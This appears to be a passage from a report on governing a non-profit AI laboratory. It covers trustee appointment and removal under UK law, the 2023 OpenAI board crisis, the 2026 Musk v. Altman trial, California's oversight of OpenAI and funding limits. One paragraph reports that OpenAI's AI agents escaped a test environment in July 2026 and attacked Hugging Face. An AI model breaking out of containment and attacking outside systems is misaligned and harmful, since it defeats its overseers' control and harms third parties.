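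A guardian that appoints the whole board can choose people who understand the mission and work well together, but anyone who captures the guardian can control every appointment. In the table, a guardian under the company's influence would hand over six seats in two rounds, just as a captured board would. A guardian with three seats and a power of removal would still have plenty of influence but would be less worth capturing.

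The last method is open recruitment by an independent panel, which advertises each vacancy, interviews candidates and makes the appointment. This can find people the founders have never met, but the people who choose the panel or write the job description can still influence the result. For example, requiring "experience of growing an AI business" would exclude most academics and favour people who own shares in AI companies.

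A laboratory with nine trustees could let a guardian charity, a group of universities and an independent panel appoint three each, with each body filling one vacancy a year. A company that wanted a majority would then have to influence two different kinds of body, and a donation that influenced the universities might not influence the panel.

Nine is also a conventional size. The Good Governance Steering Group's *Charity Governance Code* (2025), the main set of voluntary standards for British charity boards, suggests between five and twelve trustees. It also recommends advertising vacancies and choosing candidates on merit. Where members elect trustees, it recommends teaching the new trustees the difference between representing their voters' views and acting in the charity's best interests. Trustees appointed by a university or guardian need the same training.

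*Board effectiveness*, from an earlier edition of the Charity Governance Code, suggested that a nominations committee lead the search for new board members and make recommendations to the board. This improves the search, but the board can still ignore the recommendations.

### How members remove a company director

Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a company's members remove a director before the end of a term by ordinary resolution, which needs more than half of the votes. *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a guide by the law firm LegalVision, notes that nothing in a company's articles or in any agreement can exclude this right.

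The removal process takes at least four weeks because the resolution needs 28 days' special notice. The director can send the members a written reply and speak at the meeting. The members cannot use a written resolution instead (Insolvency Service, *Decision making and meetings*, 2011). Parliament required a meeting to protect the director's right to be heard, according to the official notes on the *Companies Act 2006*.

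Suppose the charity is a company whose ten members are its nine trustees and a guardian, with one vote each. Its articles also let the trustees remove a colleague if six of the other eight agree. Three of those eight can block the removal, because only five are left to support it. Four allied trustees can therefore protect one another from such a vote indefinitely.

Section 168 gives the other five trustees a second chance. If the guardian votes with them, they have six of the ten members' votes, which is enough to remove anyone. The director and her three friends have only four. If the guardian abstains, the five still win by five votes to four. If it sides with the director, the vote is tied five to five and the resolution fails.

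Six votes can also remove a good trustee. If six trustees wanted to accept the AI company's offer, they could dismiss the three who objected, even if the guardian had appointed all three and voted to keep them.

### Using extra votes to protect a trustee

The articles cannot raise the threshold for removal, but they can change how many votes each member has. The House of Lords allowed this in *Bushell v Faith* (1970). A brother and two sisters each owned 100 shares in a property company, and its articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him. The sisters' 200 votes to remove their brother therefore lost to his 300. *Shareholders v. Directors* (2016) describes how this kept a director with one third of the shares in office.

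Most of the judges upheld the article, as the extracts in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office* show. Lord Reid thought the article's purpose was obviously to evade the Act, but agreed with the result "with some reluctance". Lord Donovan pointed out that Parliament knew companies gave some shares extra votes and could have banned the practice here. He also thought small family companies might have good reasons to protect a director.

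A laboratory could use the same device to protect the guardian's appointees. If the guardian had nine votes on any resolution to remove one of them, all nine trustees together could only tie the vote, and the resolution would fail. With ten votes, the guardian could also remove its own appointee alone.

The guardian should hold the extra votes, rather than the trustees. If each trustee had enough votes to block his own removal, those votes would protect an incompetent chair as much as an honest dissenter.

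A charity would take some legal risk, because *Bushell* concerned a family company with shares. The reasoning should extend to a company limited by guarantee, since its articles can also set how many votes each member has. But the Supreme Court held in *Lehtimäki v Cooper* that members of a charitable company must use their votes for the charity's purposes, so a guardian could not properly vote just to keep a friend on the board.

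Section 168 does not affect any other power to remove a director. The articles could therefore let the guardian dismiss its own appointees by written notice, which would avoid the four-week wait. They should also let whoever appointed a departing trustee choose the replacement. Otherwise the six trustees who favour the deal could try to fill the empty seats with allies.

Founders should be careful about letting trustees expel one another. In *Shuttleworth v Cox Brothers* (1927), a company had appointed its directors for life, then changed its articles so that a director had to leave if all the others asked him to in writing. The Court of Appeal allowed the change because reasonable people could think it benefited the company. A laboratory's trustees might use such a clause to remove a disruptive colleague, but they might also use it to remove the only one willing to question a licence.

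Dismissing a director can also be expensive. In *Southern Foundries v Shirlaw* (1940), a company had promised its managing director the job for ten years. After about three years, another company removed him from the board, using a power it had gained under new articles. He could not be managing director without being a director, so the House of Lords held that his employer had broken the contract, even though an outsider had made the decision. A laboratory whose guardian has a similar power should give its chief executive a contract with a normal notice period and no guaranteed board seat.

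### Removal in CIOs and trusts

Section 168 applies only to companies. In a CIO, the constitution decides how trustees leave, so founders who want members to be able to remove trustees must write in that power. If they don't, the members can amend the constitution later, but this takes 75% of the votes at a meeting. With ten members voting, that is eight votes, rather than the six needed for a simple majority. In a foundation CIO, the trustees are the only members, so a members' vote would be a vote by the trustees themselves.

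A trust has no members, and its deed sets out who can remove a trustee. If the deed doesn't cover this, the Trustee Act 1925 lets the other trustees replace someone who refuses to act or is unfit or incapable. It doesn't let them replace a trustee just because they disagree with her. A court can also remove a trustee whose continued presence would harm the trust, but few people would start a lawsuit over a questionable research project.

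A founder who chooses a trust or a foundation CIO should therefore give the guardian an express power to remove the board. An ordinary company has an advantage here, because its members can remove directors even if the articles say otherwise.

### OpenAI's directors and their chief executive

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Several of the people involved testified about these events in May 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who alleged that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission.

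Their testimony is first-hand but contested. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury decided Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding on whether the directors or Altman had behaved well.

The directors complained mainly that they were not kept informed. Helen Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch.

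The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board with Toner, had been cautiously optimistic about a structure she thought could resist investors. But it relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and she said the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He eventually raised them with Toner. In a memo to the board, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner said no single incident led to the dismissal. Altman disputed testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the jury he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to CBS News' *OpenAI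 chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

If the directors' account is accurate, they spent much of their time supervising a company without being able to see what it was doing. Their strongest evidence came from an executive who chose to speak up, and a more cautious executive might have said nothing.

### How staff and a funder reversed the decision

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November without warning Microsoft, which had invested $13bn in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers about the reasons and feared that many staff would leave. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

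Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and potentially much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and Fortune (2023) noted that their colleagues would join them. The staff could now threaten to leave without much risk to their careers.

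Even people who had criticised Altman wanted him back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced him, testified that he had told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). But Robertson and colleagues report that she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman but signed the staff's letter calling for his return. He told the court that he did it to save the company.

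The board had chosen an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, and it had lost the support of the director whose memo backed its case. Better preparation might not have saved the decision, given how much money the staff and Microsoft stood to lose. But the directors made the decision easier to reverse by failing to explain it convincingly while people were choosing whom to support.

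Altman then asked Nadella and two other Microsoft executives who should sit on the new board, in a text conversation on 21 November described by GeekWire. Microsoft's chief technology officer responded to one name with "strong, strong no". Nadella admitted in court that he had opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

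By that evening, Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft's president thought Summers was "too risky". Altman asked the executives whether they would accept the plan, and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. All three became directors.

None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he replied that the board needed maturity and that he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

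Microsoft had no formal right to choose anyone. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. According to California Insider, Altman's lawyer got him to clarify that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had approved Altman's dismissal, left the board.

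Because OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, the parties could settle the dispute by agreeing with the departing directors on who would replace them. If three independent institutions had each controlled a third of the seats, Altman and Microsoft would have had to persuade two of them to get a majority. The staff could still have threatened to leave, but the directors could not have negotiated over seats that the institutions controlled.

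Altman later said, in a podcast interview that came up at the trial, that the board had been legally able to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure.

### Preparing to dismiss a chief executive

A small laboratory could face similar pressure, particularly if one company supplies all its computing power and is willing to hire its researchers. Its board should assume that a dismissed chief executive will immediately contact the supplier and the staff.

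The board should write down its reasons in a form it can show staff the same day. It should ask the interim chief executive privately whether she supports the decision, not just whether she will take the job. It also needs to know how long the laboratory could run if its main supplier withdrew. A contract that requires ninety days' notice would give the laboratory time to find another supplier.

Nadella thought a director should have called him before the dismissal, which would be ordinary courtesy in a commercial partnership. But a funder who hears the plan in advance has a chance to stop it, and the trustees may be dismissing the chief executive partly for being too close to that funder. The trustees could call the funder after they vote and before they tell the public.

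### Giving trustees better information

Trustees can reduce their dependence on the chief executive by hearing from other people regularly. The Good Governance Steering Group recommends that boards give staff a way to offer "honest, direct feedback". In a laboratory, two trustees could meet researchers twice a year without managers present. The head of safety should report to both the board and the chief executive, who should need the board's approval to dismiss her.

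The constitution could also list events that the chief executive must report in advance, such as a model release, a new exclusive licence or a change in safety testing. A sensible list would have covered ChatGPT's launch. If the chief executive failed to report a listed event, the trustees could point to a specific breach instead of proving a pattern of behaviour.

Outside advice matters because trustees may not be able to judge what staff tell them. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Under the Code, boards should have access to independent professional advice when they need it. A laboratory should set aside money for this advice each year and let any three trustees spend it, because a majority that wants to approve a release has little reason to pay for a second opinion.

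### Terms, pay and conflicts of interest

The Code treats nine years as the normal limit on a trustee's service. A charity that reappoints someone after that should review the decision rigorously and explain it in its annual report. Three terms of three years would fit this limit, but a trustee who wants another term has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

A single six-year term would remove that incentive. With nine trustees, three could retire every two years, so a company that controlled every appointment would need two years after the first round to gain a majority, instead of one. But the laboratory might be stuck with a lazy trustee for six years, or with an expert whose knowledge of AI had gone out of date.

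People can also use term limits to remove opponents, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. The guardian should have to consent to any change in the length of terms, and a new limit should apply only to people appointed after it.

Trustees are normally unpaid, which suits people who are rich or retired, or who have generous employers. Paying each of nine trustees £500 a day for twenty days' work would cost £90,000 a year, about 1% of what ARIA planned to spend annually on its laboratory. That seems cheap if it gets them to read the safety reports. But a trustee who relied on the fee might be less willing to object or resign. The guardian could set the fee, which should never depend on the laboratory's income.

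Conflicts of interest are harder to control because so many AI experts have ties to AI companies. In *New code of governance consultation*, its response to an earlier draft of the Code, the Charity Commission said its casework showed that conflicts were a continuing problem for charities, and it supported publishing a register of interests. An AI laboratory's register should cover shares, consultancy work, research grants and the jobs of close relatives. It should also cover job offers, since a trustee who hopes to work for a company may be as conflicted as one who recently worked there.

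A trustee with a conflict of interest should leave the room before the discussion, not just abstain from the vote. If five of the nine trustees had to leave, the remaining four might be too few to make a valid decision, or might all have been chosen by the same body. The constitution could refer such decisions to the guardian, but it would be better to avoid the problem by allowing no more than two or three trustees with ties to AI companies. The board would still have some members who know how those companies work.

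The Code is voluntary. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Statement on the new Charity Governance Code (2025)* (2025) describes its approach as "apply or explain", so a charity can depart from a recommendation if it gives a reason. A funder could make the parts it cares about compulsory by writing them into the grant agreement. Founders could put the appointment rules, terms and reporting duties in the constitution, and the trustees would then need at least a 75% vote of the members to remove those provisions.

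## Who can enforce the mission when the board will not?

Trustees who break their own constitution are unlikely to enforce it against themselves. Suppose a laboratory exists "to develop AI that people can safely rely on", and its board has moved thirty of its forty researchers onto a chatbot for its largest funder. The constitution may forbid this, but to enforce it, someone outside the board needs the legal right to object and enough evidence to persuade a regulator or a judge.

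### Who can act in England and Wales

The Charity Commission has the widest powers. Under the Charities Act 2011, it can open a formal inquiry into a charity, demand documents and question people. If it then finds misconduct or mismanagement, or a need to protect the charity's property, it can suspend a trustee, freeze a bank account or appoint an interim manager. It normally has to find both a need to protect the property and misconduct or mismanagement before it can remove a trustee permanently. It can also direct trustees to take or avoid a particular step, and they can appeal to a tribunal.

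In the chatbot case, the Commission could order the trustees not to sign another contract with the funder, but only if it concluded that signing would be misconduct or mismanagement. It tends to defer to any reasonable decision by a board. The trustees would argue that people rely on chatbots, so a better chatbot serves the objects. This would be much harder to argue if the objects limited the laboratory to research on safety.

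The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, protects charities on behalf of the Crown and can take trustees to court without anyone's permission. The Commission can bring the same kind of case if the Attorney General agrees. But the Attorney General is a minister with many other duties, and a dispute over one laboratory's research plan would have to be serious to attract attention.

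Section 115 of the Charities Act also lets "any person interested in the charity" go to court over how its trustees run it. That person needs permission from the Commission or, if the Commission refuses, from a High Court judge. The Commission must normally refuse if it could deal with the problem itself, even though it may not have the staff to act soon.

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies has similar powers over CICs. Under the 2004 Act that created CICs, the Regulator can investigate a CIC, appoint or remove its directors, bring in a manager, sue in the company's name and ask a court to wind it up. But it must use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. The Regulator opened no formal investigations in 2024/25.

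In an ordinary non-profit company, the members have to enforce the constitution themselves.

| Who can act | Type of body | Strongest powers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Commission | Charities | Suspend or remove trustees, appoint an interim manager, give directions | Must open an inquiry and find grounds such as misconduct |
| Attorney General | Charities | Take trustees to court | Has many other duties |
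| Person with an interest in the charity | Charities | Take trustees to court | Needs permission from the Commission or a judge |
| CIC Regulator | CICs | Remove directors, appoint a manager, ask a court to wind up the company | Relies heavily on complaints, and must intervene no more than necessary |
| Members | Companies, including CICs | Enforce the articles, or sue directors on the company's behalf | May be the same people as the directors, and need a court's permission to sue for the company |

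### Why donors and the public usually cannot sue

A donor who gives £10,000 to an AI safety charity no longer owns the money, so if the charity spends it on chatbots, she has usually lost nothing that the law recognises as hers. She could ask for permission under section 115, but English courts generally require a greater or different interest in the charity than that of ordinary members of the public. Her gift might not be enough, while a founder or member of the charity would have a better chance.

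Members of the public are in an even weaker position. If a laboratory's purpose is to benefit humanity, everyone has the same interest in its work. If the law let everyone sue, a charity might spend its grants defending itself against people who disliked its research. English law avoids this by leaving the decision to sue mostly to public officials, but if they do nothing, nobody else may be able to act.

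### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is a good test of what a private person can achieve, because he had given $38m and could afford a long trial. He sued in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On the trust claim, the two main questions were whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust through their communications with Musk, and whether Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had then broken it by restructuring the organisation (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

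Musk wanted $150bn redirected to charity and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk had sued because he could not control it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had helped with the breach. She had already begun to hear evidence about remedies. The Daily Journal reports that when the verdict arrived, an expert was explaining how he had traced $134bn of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

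Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, which made August 2021 the cut-off. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10bn in 2023. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case over timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

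OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict "substantive", saying it meant Musk had held back his claims so he could use them against a competitor. But the jury never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law academics Murray and Andhov (2026), argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties.

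They seem to be right, and the difficulty is worse when a mission drifts gradually. In 2019 OpenAI's non-profit still had full control of its new subsidiary, so a donor who sued then would have had little to complain about. By 2023 the complaint was stronger, but in the jury's view it was too late. A donor in this position has to sue before knowing how far the mission will drift.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes a separate appeal, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

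### English time limits

An English court might not have needed to decide when the breach happened. Under the Limitation Act 1980, a beneficiary usually has six years to sue trustees for breach of trust. In *Attorney General v Cocke* (1988), Harman J held that this limit did not apply when the Attorney General sued the trustees of a charitable trust, because such a trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiary in the ordinary sense.

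This rule is useful when a mission changes slowly. If a charitable trust began to favour a commercial partner in 2019 and the damage became obvious only in 2027, the Attorney General could still rely on what the trustees did in 2019.

The rule in *Cocke* may not give unlimited time to bring claims involving a charitable company, the form that most laboratories would choose. A company owns its property itself and can sue its own directors, so a court could treat it much like a beneficiary and apply the six-year limit. That limit has exceptions for fraud and for property that the directors still hold.

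A late claim also achieves less in practice. If the laboratory sold its best model seven years ago, a court might order the trustees to pay compensation, but it could not take back what the buyer had learned from it.

### What California can enforce against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power than Musk and used it to negotiate. His office investigated for a year and a half before it agreed terms for OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

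Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI's non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. He can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review a change of control or another major change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

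But the memorandum sets no fine for breaking a promise. Only the attorney general and the non-profit are parties to it, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken its terms can do little except complain to him. A coalition of campaigners has done this, asking Attorney General Bonta for an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets and a review of whether its governance protects against conflicts of interest, in a letter that the Economic Security Project publicised.

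In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI on twenty commitments it had made to California, most of which it had also made to Delaware. The group considered that OpenAI had kept five and possibly broken three. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach, and gave no clear verdict on the other four. These ratings mainly show how few of the commitments an outsider can verify. The group opposed OpenAI's original restructuring, but it credits OpenAI where it can.

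### Has OpenAI's safety committee used its powers?

The most important promise concerns the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's case that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said the company had not resisted.

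The delays the committee imposed are the best evidence that the structure works, but OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or why. A two-day delay for missing paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay that let a competitor launch first.

The committee may also lack the staff to oversee the company closely. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time to support them, although the Foundation is entitled to staff from the company. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

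In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. On 27 June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the same tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

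California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta could presumably have made these claims against a company that had never been a charity, so the lawsuit gives little evidence of how useful the 2025 promises are. The quarterly meetings may have helped his office understand OpenAI, but nothing about their content is public.

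### Two deadlines in October 2026

By late October 2026, OpenAI had to have a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. In July it instead appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

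OpenAI then met the deadline about seven weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The company clearly did not choose him to avoid awkward questions, since he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

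It is less clear that Christiano's appointment matches the memorandum's wording, which says that "at least one current NFP director" will serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, an existing director should have left the company's board, and nobody did. If it refers to the date of the deadline, Christiano qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review published a year after the deal, accepts that he does but objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

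The other deadline was for a public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. The memorandum requires one "at least annually", without naming a date, and Not For Private Gain took this to mean the first was due soon after late October. OpenAI had published none by September. The group wants the report to cover how the company defines a safety decision, when the committee has intervened, and how much money and staff the committee receives.

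An organisation can more easily report that it has followed its mission when the mission is vague. OpenAI's early filings were specific enough for a critic to compare with its later conduct, describing a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The scholar Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because OpenAI's present mission does not explicitly mention it.

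*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. The committee's two delays count slightly against this, though it is hard to say how much without knowing what they cost the company. OpenAI's record so far suggests that outsiders can enforce a promise to appoint a director by a certain date far more easily than a promise to put the mission first.

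### Give the guardian a right to sue

A British laboratory can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who will enforce its mission. A guardian that is already a member of the company can go to court if the trustees break the articles. If the company is a charity, the guardian might still need permission to sue under section 115, although it should easily count as an interested person.

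The laboratory should also make its main promises to the guardian in a separate deed, which could include the guardian's rights to see safety reports and to approve exclusive licences. Enforcing a deed may be simpler than complaining about how the trustees run the charity, and the guardian would normally have twelve years to sue, compared with six for an ordinary contract. The deed could not oblige the trustees to act against the charity's interests, so it should mostly repeat what the constitution says.

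Compensation would be of little use to the guardian. If the laboratory licensed its best model to an AI company without consent, the guardian would not have lost any money, so a court might award it almost nothing. The guardian needs a court order to stop the licence, and must ask for one before the company receives the model. The deed should therefore require at least thirty days' notice of any such transaction.

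The guardian must also be able to pay for a lawsuit. A modest endowment for investigations would probably not cover a High Court trial. If the guardian lost, it would usually have to pay much of the other side's costs as well as its own. The founders could ask several funders to contribute to a reserve of perhaps £500,000 that the guardian may use only for legal action. Trustees who know about the reserve will take a warning letter from the guardian more seriously.

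The laboratory could cover the cost of routine reviews, as OpenAI's Foundation pays for California's experts. The laboratory's board should not be able to refuse a reasonable bill, because it could then deprive the guardian of advice on any controversial deal.

### Put conditions in the grant

A funder can protect the mission through its grant agreement, whatever the laboratory's legal form. The agreement could forbid the laboratory from changing its objects, removing its guardian or granting an exclusive licence without the required consents.

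Withholding money is easier than getting it back. ARIA's £18m over two years would come to £2.25m a quarter. If the trustees broke a condition after the fifth payment, the funder could keep the remaining £6.75m. Recovering the £11.25m already paid would be much harder, because most of it would have been spent on salaries and computing power. Demanding the whole sum could bankrupt the laboratory, and the trustees might not believe the threat if they knew the funder wanted the research to survive.

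A better clause would require the laboratory to repay any unspent grant money and the current value of any equipment it had bought with the grant. It could also require the laboratory to license its existing research to another charity so that the work could continue. Repayment should stay in proportion to the grant, since English courts will not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

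The conditions under which a funder can reclaim its money need to be specific. If the funder could do so whenever it was dissatisfied with the laboratory's "commitment to the mission", it could use the clause to steer the research. Limiting the clause to events that are easy to prove, such as a change to the laboratory's objects or an unapproved licence, leaves the choice of experiments to the laboratory.

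Grant conditions can also outlive the funder's interest in them. A funder that has moved on, as ARIA did from its machine-learning agenda, may not want to pay lawyers to enforce an old agreement. The agreement can name the guardian as someone else who may enforce it, which English law allows even though the guardian does not sign it. The conditions on models and patents should continue for several years after the last payment, because the models and patents are likely to be worth the most then.

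### Publish regular mission audits

A guardian or regulator can act only on what it knows. Financial auditors check whether a charity's accounts are accurate, but they don't usually check whether its research still serves its purpose, as a mission audit would. In the chatbot case, the trustees would find it hard to call the funder's product a minor side project if an auditor could report that thirty of the forty researchers had spent the year on it and only four on safety.

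OpenAI has recently started something similar for safety. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. A mission audit would need rules on all of these, but it would have to assess different things, because a company could pass every safety test while abandoning the research it was founded to do.

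The guardian should choose the auditor, and the constitution should fix how the laboratory pays for the audit. If the board could choose a new auditor each year, it would probably avoid one that had embarrassed it. The auditor should do no other work for the laboratory or its main funders during the appointment or for a year or two afterwards.

Each audit could answer the same short list of questions, so that readers can compare one year with the next:

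- How did the laboratory divide its money and researchers between projects, and how did each project serve the objects?
- Which models, licences and sales did the guardian or a safety committee question, delay or block?
- Which trustees had a conflict of interest, and did they leave the room?
- Did staff feel able to report concerns, and what happened when they did?

The auditor should interview some researchers without managers present, because researchers will often notice a change of direction first. Staff who report wrongdoing at a charity to the Charity Commission have some legal protection against retaliation, and the laboratory should tell them so.

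The laboratory should publish the audit within a fixed period, such as sixty days. It may have to leave out the details of a dangerous method, but the auditor, not the board, should decide whether each omission is necessary. The guardian should receive the full version. If the trustees ignored the audit's findings, the guardian could send it to the Commission and request an inquiry. The audit would give a busy regulator much more evidence than a complaint from a worried donor.

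## Can a locked non-profit pay for advanced AI research?

A guardian, an annual audit and a refused licence all cost money, and sceptics doubt that a non-profit could raise enough. They think advanced AI research needs so much capital, computing power and expensive staff that any laboratory will eventually give investors what they want, even if its constitution forbids it.

OpenAI is the best example for those who doubt that a locked non-profit can pay for advanced AI research. It created its subsidiary for investors after finding that it could not raise billions as a non-profit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*.

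### How far non-profit budgets fall short

The table below compares the money available to three non-profit projects with the money two companies have raised. LawZero, one of the non-profits, is a Montréal laboratory that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and the conversions assume $1.33 to the pound and C$1.40 to the US dollar.

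| Organisation | Legal form | Funding | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's planned laboratory (UK) | Non-profit, never created | £18m over two years | $24m |
| Alan Turing Institute (UK) | Charitable company limited by guarantee | £100m from the government over five years | $133m |
| LawZero (Canada) | Non-profit | Up to C$300m from two governments | $214m |
| OpenAI (US) | Public benefit corporation that a non-profit controls | $13bn from Microsoft by late 2023 | $13bn |
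| Anthropic (US) | Public benefit corporation with a guardian trust | $107bn from its flotation in November 2026 | $107bn |

Anthropic raised about 500 times as much as the two governments promised LawZero. British research grants could not close that gap. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has £1.6bn for AI over four years, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. If UKRI gave all of it to one laboratory, the total would be about 2% of what Anthropic raised in a month.

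A locked non-profit seems unable to pay for training the most advanced models, because investors provide that much money in return for a share of the profits, which a non-profit cannot offer. According to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, thinks Britain is unlikely to match the largest laboratories' funding.

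### Research that does not need a frontier model

Plenty of useful AI research does not involve training an advanced model. The organisations that assess OpenAI's models for safety, for example, need skilled staff and access to the models, which OpenAI has already paid to train.

A laboratory can also build a more specialised model. KultureGeek's *IA souveraine* points out that such a model can cost less to train and run, and can be easier to evaluate. For example, a model that looks for faults in an electricity grid doesn't have to write well about other subjects. ARIA originally wanted narrow tools like this.

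Research on other people's models is cheap but depends on their permission. In June 2026 the American government temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models outside the United States. UA.News also reports that leading laboratories asked for their models to be kept from Britain's AI safety institute until its American counterpart had checked them. A British charity set up to test those models would have been unable to do so. A developer could also withdraw access after the charity published an embarrassing paper. The charity can reduce this risk by working with several developers and studying some models whose weights it can download and keep.

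LawZero is somewhere in between. It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to reason transparently and have no goals of its own, which it hopes to use as a guardrail for today's most advanced models. It is hard to know whether C$300m will be enough. If the system has to be nearly as capable as the models it checks, its costs will rise with theirs.

Staff are the other large expense. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute offered a senior language-model researcher between £96,000 and £115,000 a year (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). Forty researchers on the higher salary would cost £4.6m a year before pensions and employer's taxes, about half of what ARIA planned to spend annually. If an AI company offered to double their pay, matching the offer would use up that whole budget. A non-profit can't match such offers, so it has to recruit people who would accept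 less money to do this particular work, and expect to lose some of them anyway.

### What each source of money buys

A body without shares can still raise money in several ways. Its funders get no vote, but they all gain some influence.

| Source | What it can pay for | How the provider can influence the research |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Salaries and projects for a fixed period | Sets milestones and decides whether to renew |
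| Donations | Anything, unless the donor attaches conditions | Hints at what would earn another gift |
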